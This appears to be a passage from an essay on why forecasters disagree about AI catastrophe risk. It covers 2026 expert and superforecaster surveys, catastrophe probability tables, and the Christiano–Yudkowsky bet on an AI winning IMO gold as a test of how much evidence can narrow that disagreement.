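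The panel answered the question again in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the two sets of answers for the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the difference between them fell from 0.36 to 0.17. In the second round, 15 per cent of participants gave an answer more than one level higher than their first, 11 per cent gave one more than one level lower, and the rest stayed within one level.

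By then the two groups had almost the same expectations of AI's impact:

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of level 8 by 2040 | 35% | 34% |
| Chance of level 9 | 24% | 23% |
| Chance of level 10 | 11% | 8.5% |
| Median year for artificial general intelligence, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |
| Median year for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 |

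(The survey defined artificial general intelligence roughly as affordable AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work.)

Events probably contributed a lot to the shift. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts by several groups, including the panel's and his own, against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and experts somewhat less. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel had expected a lower score. AI reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher had expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems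 in September 2026.

But Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far. The skeptics in the 2023 study had argued mainly that capable AI would take a long time to displace people, and test scores are little help in predicting how long that will take. Someone with their views could accept every surprise on Todd's list and still expect a slow transition.

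### Agreement on progress and agreement on catastrophe

People can agree on how large AI's impact will be and still disagree about how dangerous it will be, because a technology as important as the rise of humans could be wonderful or terrible. In the same 2026 survey, 70 per cent of superforecasters and 58 per cent of experts thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive.

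The panel forecast the risk of catastrophe in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Experts gave separate probabilities of catastrophe under slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

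| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

With these figures for 2100, if Alice and Bob disagreed only about speed, their estimates could differ by at most a factor of five. The 2023 medians differed by a factor of 167.

The institute's summary of the 2026 survey gives these catastrophe medians for experts only. In the 2022 tournament, which used the same threshold of a tenth of the population, the median for 2100 was 12 per cent among AI experts and 2.1 per cent among superforecasters. We can't tell from the near-identical forecasts of AI's impact in 2026 whether that difference has shrunk.

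We also cannot compare the panel directly with the 2023 study, whose organisers sought out two opposed groups. The panel draws on many fields and includes people with moderate views. The 2023 question also concerned a much more severe outcome than the death of a tenth of humanity. If the panel converges on AI progress, that is therefore no evidence that the concerned and skeptical groups of 2023 have converged on the risk of catastrophe.

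A smaller disaster would be a weak test of who is right, because an event that someone already expects can't change their mind much. The panel also forecast whether AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70 per cent chance, and the median expert 62 per cent. If Bob gives it 70 per cent and a later catastrophe 0.12 per cent, seeing the event happen can raise his estimate of catastrophe to at most 0.12/0.7, or 0.17 per cent. If Alice also gives the event 70 per cent but starts at 20 per cent for catastrophe, her estimate could rise to at most 29 per cent.

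Forecasters might also draw opposite lessons from the same disaster. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some panelists doubted that a catastrophe would ever kill a tenth of humanity, because they expected earlier disasters to lead governments to impose protective rules. They could see a moderate disaster as partly good news, while someone who thinks governments would respond too slowly would see it as a step towards something worse.

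AI systems also give different estimates of the risk. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading models for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050, using a threshold of at least a tenth of the population. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent, with a median of 6. Such models learn from overlapping text, so a fivefold difference suggests that estimates can diverge even when much of the evidence is shared. However, the models come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and differences in training may also affect which probabilities they will state.

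### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

The 2023 participants expected the answers to even their best short-run questions to close only about a twentieth of the gap. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, had already looked for such questions in November 2021, when they argued about the future of AI. Christiano thought a sudden leap in AI's power less likely than Yudkowsky did, and put its probability at 30 per cent. They knew each other's views well but had trouble finding near-term predictions on which they differed.

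Christiano (2022) reports in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that he and Yudkowsky looked for a clean disagreement about something that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and that would be settled before the decisive period, but could not find one. Yudkowsky named some outcomes he thought fitted Christiano's picture better than his own, such as the world economy doubling within some four-year period before the end of the world. But Yudkowsky could win a bet on that only when the end was already close.

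Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one question on which their forecasts differed, which was whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at 16 per cent or more. Christiano also gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the Olympiads held by then.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced that a model had solved five of the six IMO problems, just enough for gold. Neither model solved the sixth, which was by far the hardest. OpenAI said its model had worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*). Christiano conceded to Yudkowsky.

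Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who trusted their views equally beforehand should, by the simplest rule, trust Yudkowsky's twice as much afterwards. If no AI had won gold, the shift would have favored Christiano by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. At a factor of two per bet, Alice and Bob would need about eight independent bets, all won by the same side, to close the factor of 208 between their odds. Each bet would also have to bear on catastrophe as directly as this one bore on mathematics.

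Even a factor of two is too much for this bet. One reader thought a factor of 1.05 was more reasonable because neither man had studied the question for long, and Christiano agreed that doubling was unreasonable as a general rule. He also wrote that the bet tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in and had little to do with deep facts about intelligence. He and Yudkowsky had been unable to identify a disagreement on the questions that did bear on such facts. When the result came in, another reader admitted losing track of which underlying views the bet was supposed to test.

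Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the contest was a poor measure of new ability, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was far harder than any it had managed. Christiano was not unusually cautious about AI mathematics, since his losing forecast of 8 per cent was more than three times the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent.

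He had, however, said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to perhaps 40 per cent, and of a sudden leap from 30 to perhaps 50, roughly doubling the odds in each case. Before the 2025 contest, he wrote in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. By September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). One contest result that roughly doubles the odds can account for little of that alarm.

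Alice and Bob could copy Christiano's method with a larger set of questions. They would keep only the questions where their probabilities differ by at least a factor of two, and write down beforehand how each answer would change their probability of catastrophe. If they can't find such questions, they should expect their odds to stay about as far apart as they are now, even after years of watching the same events.
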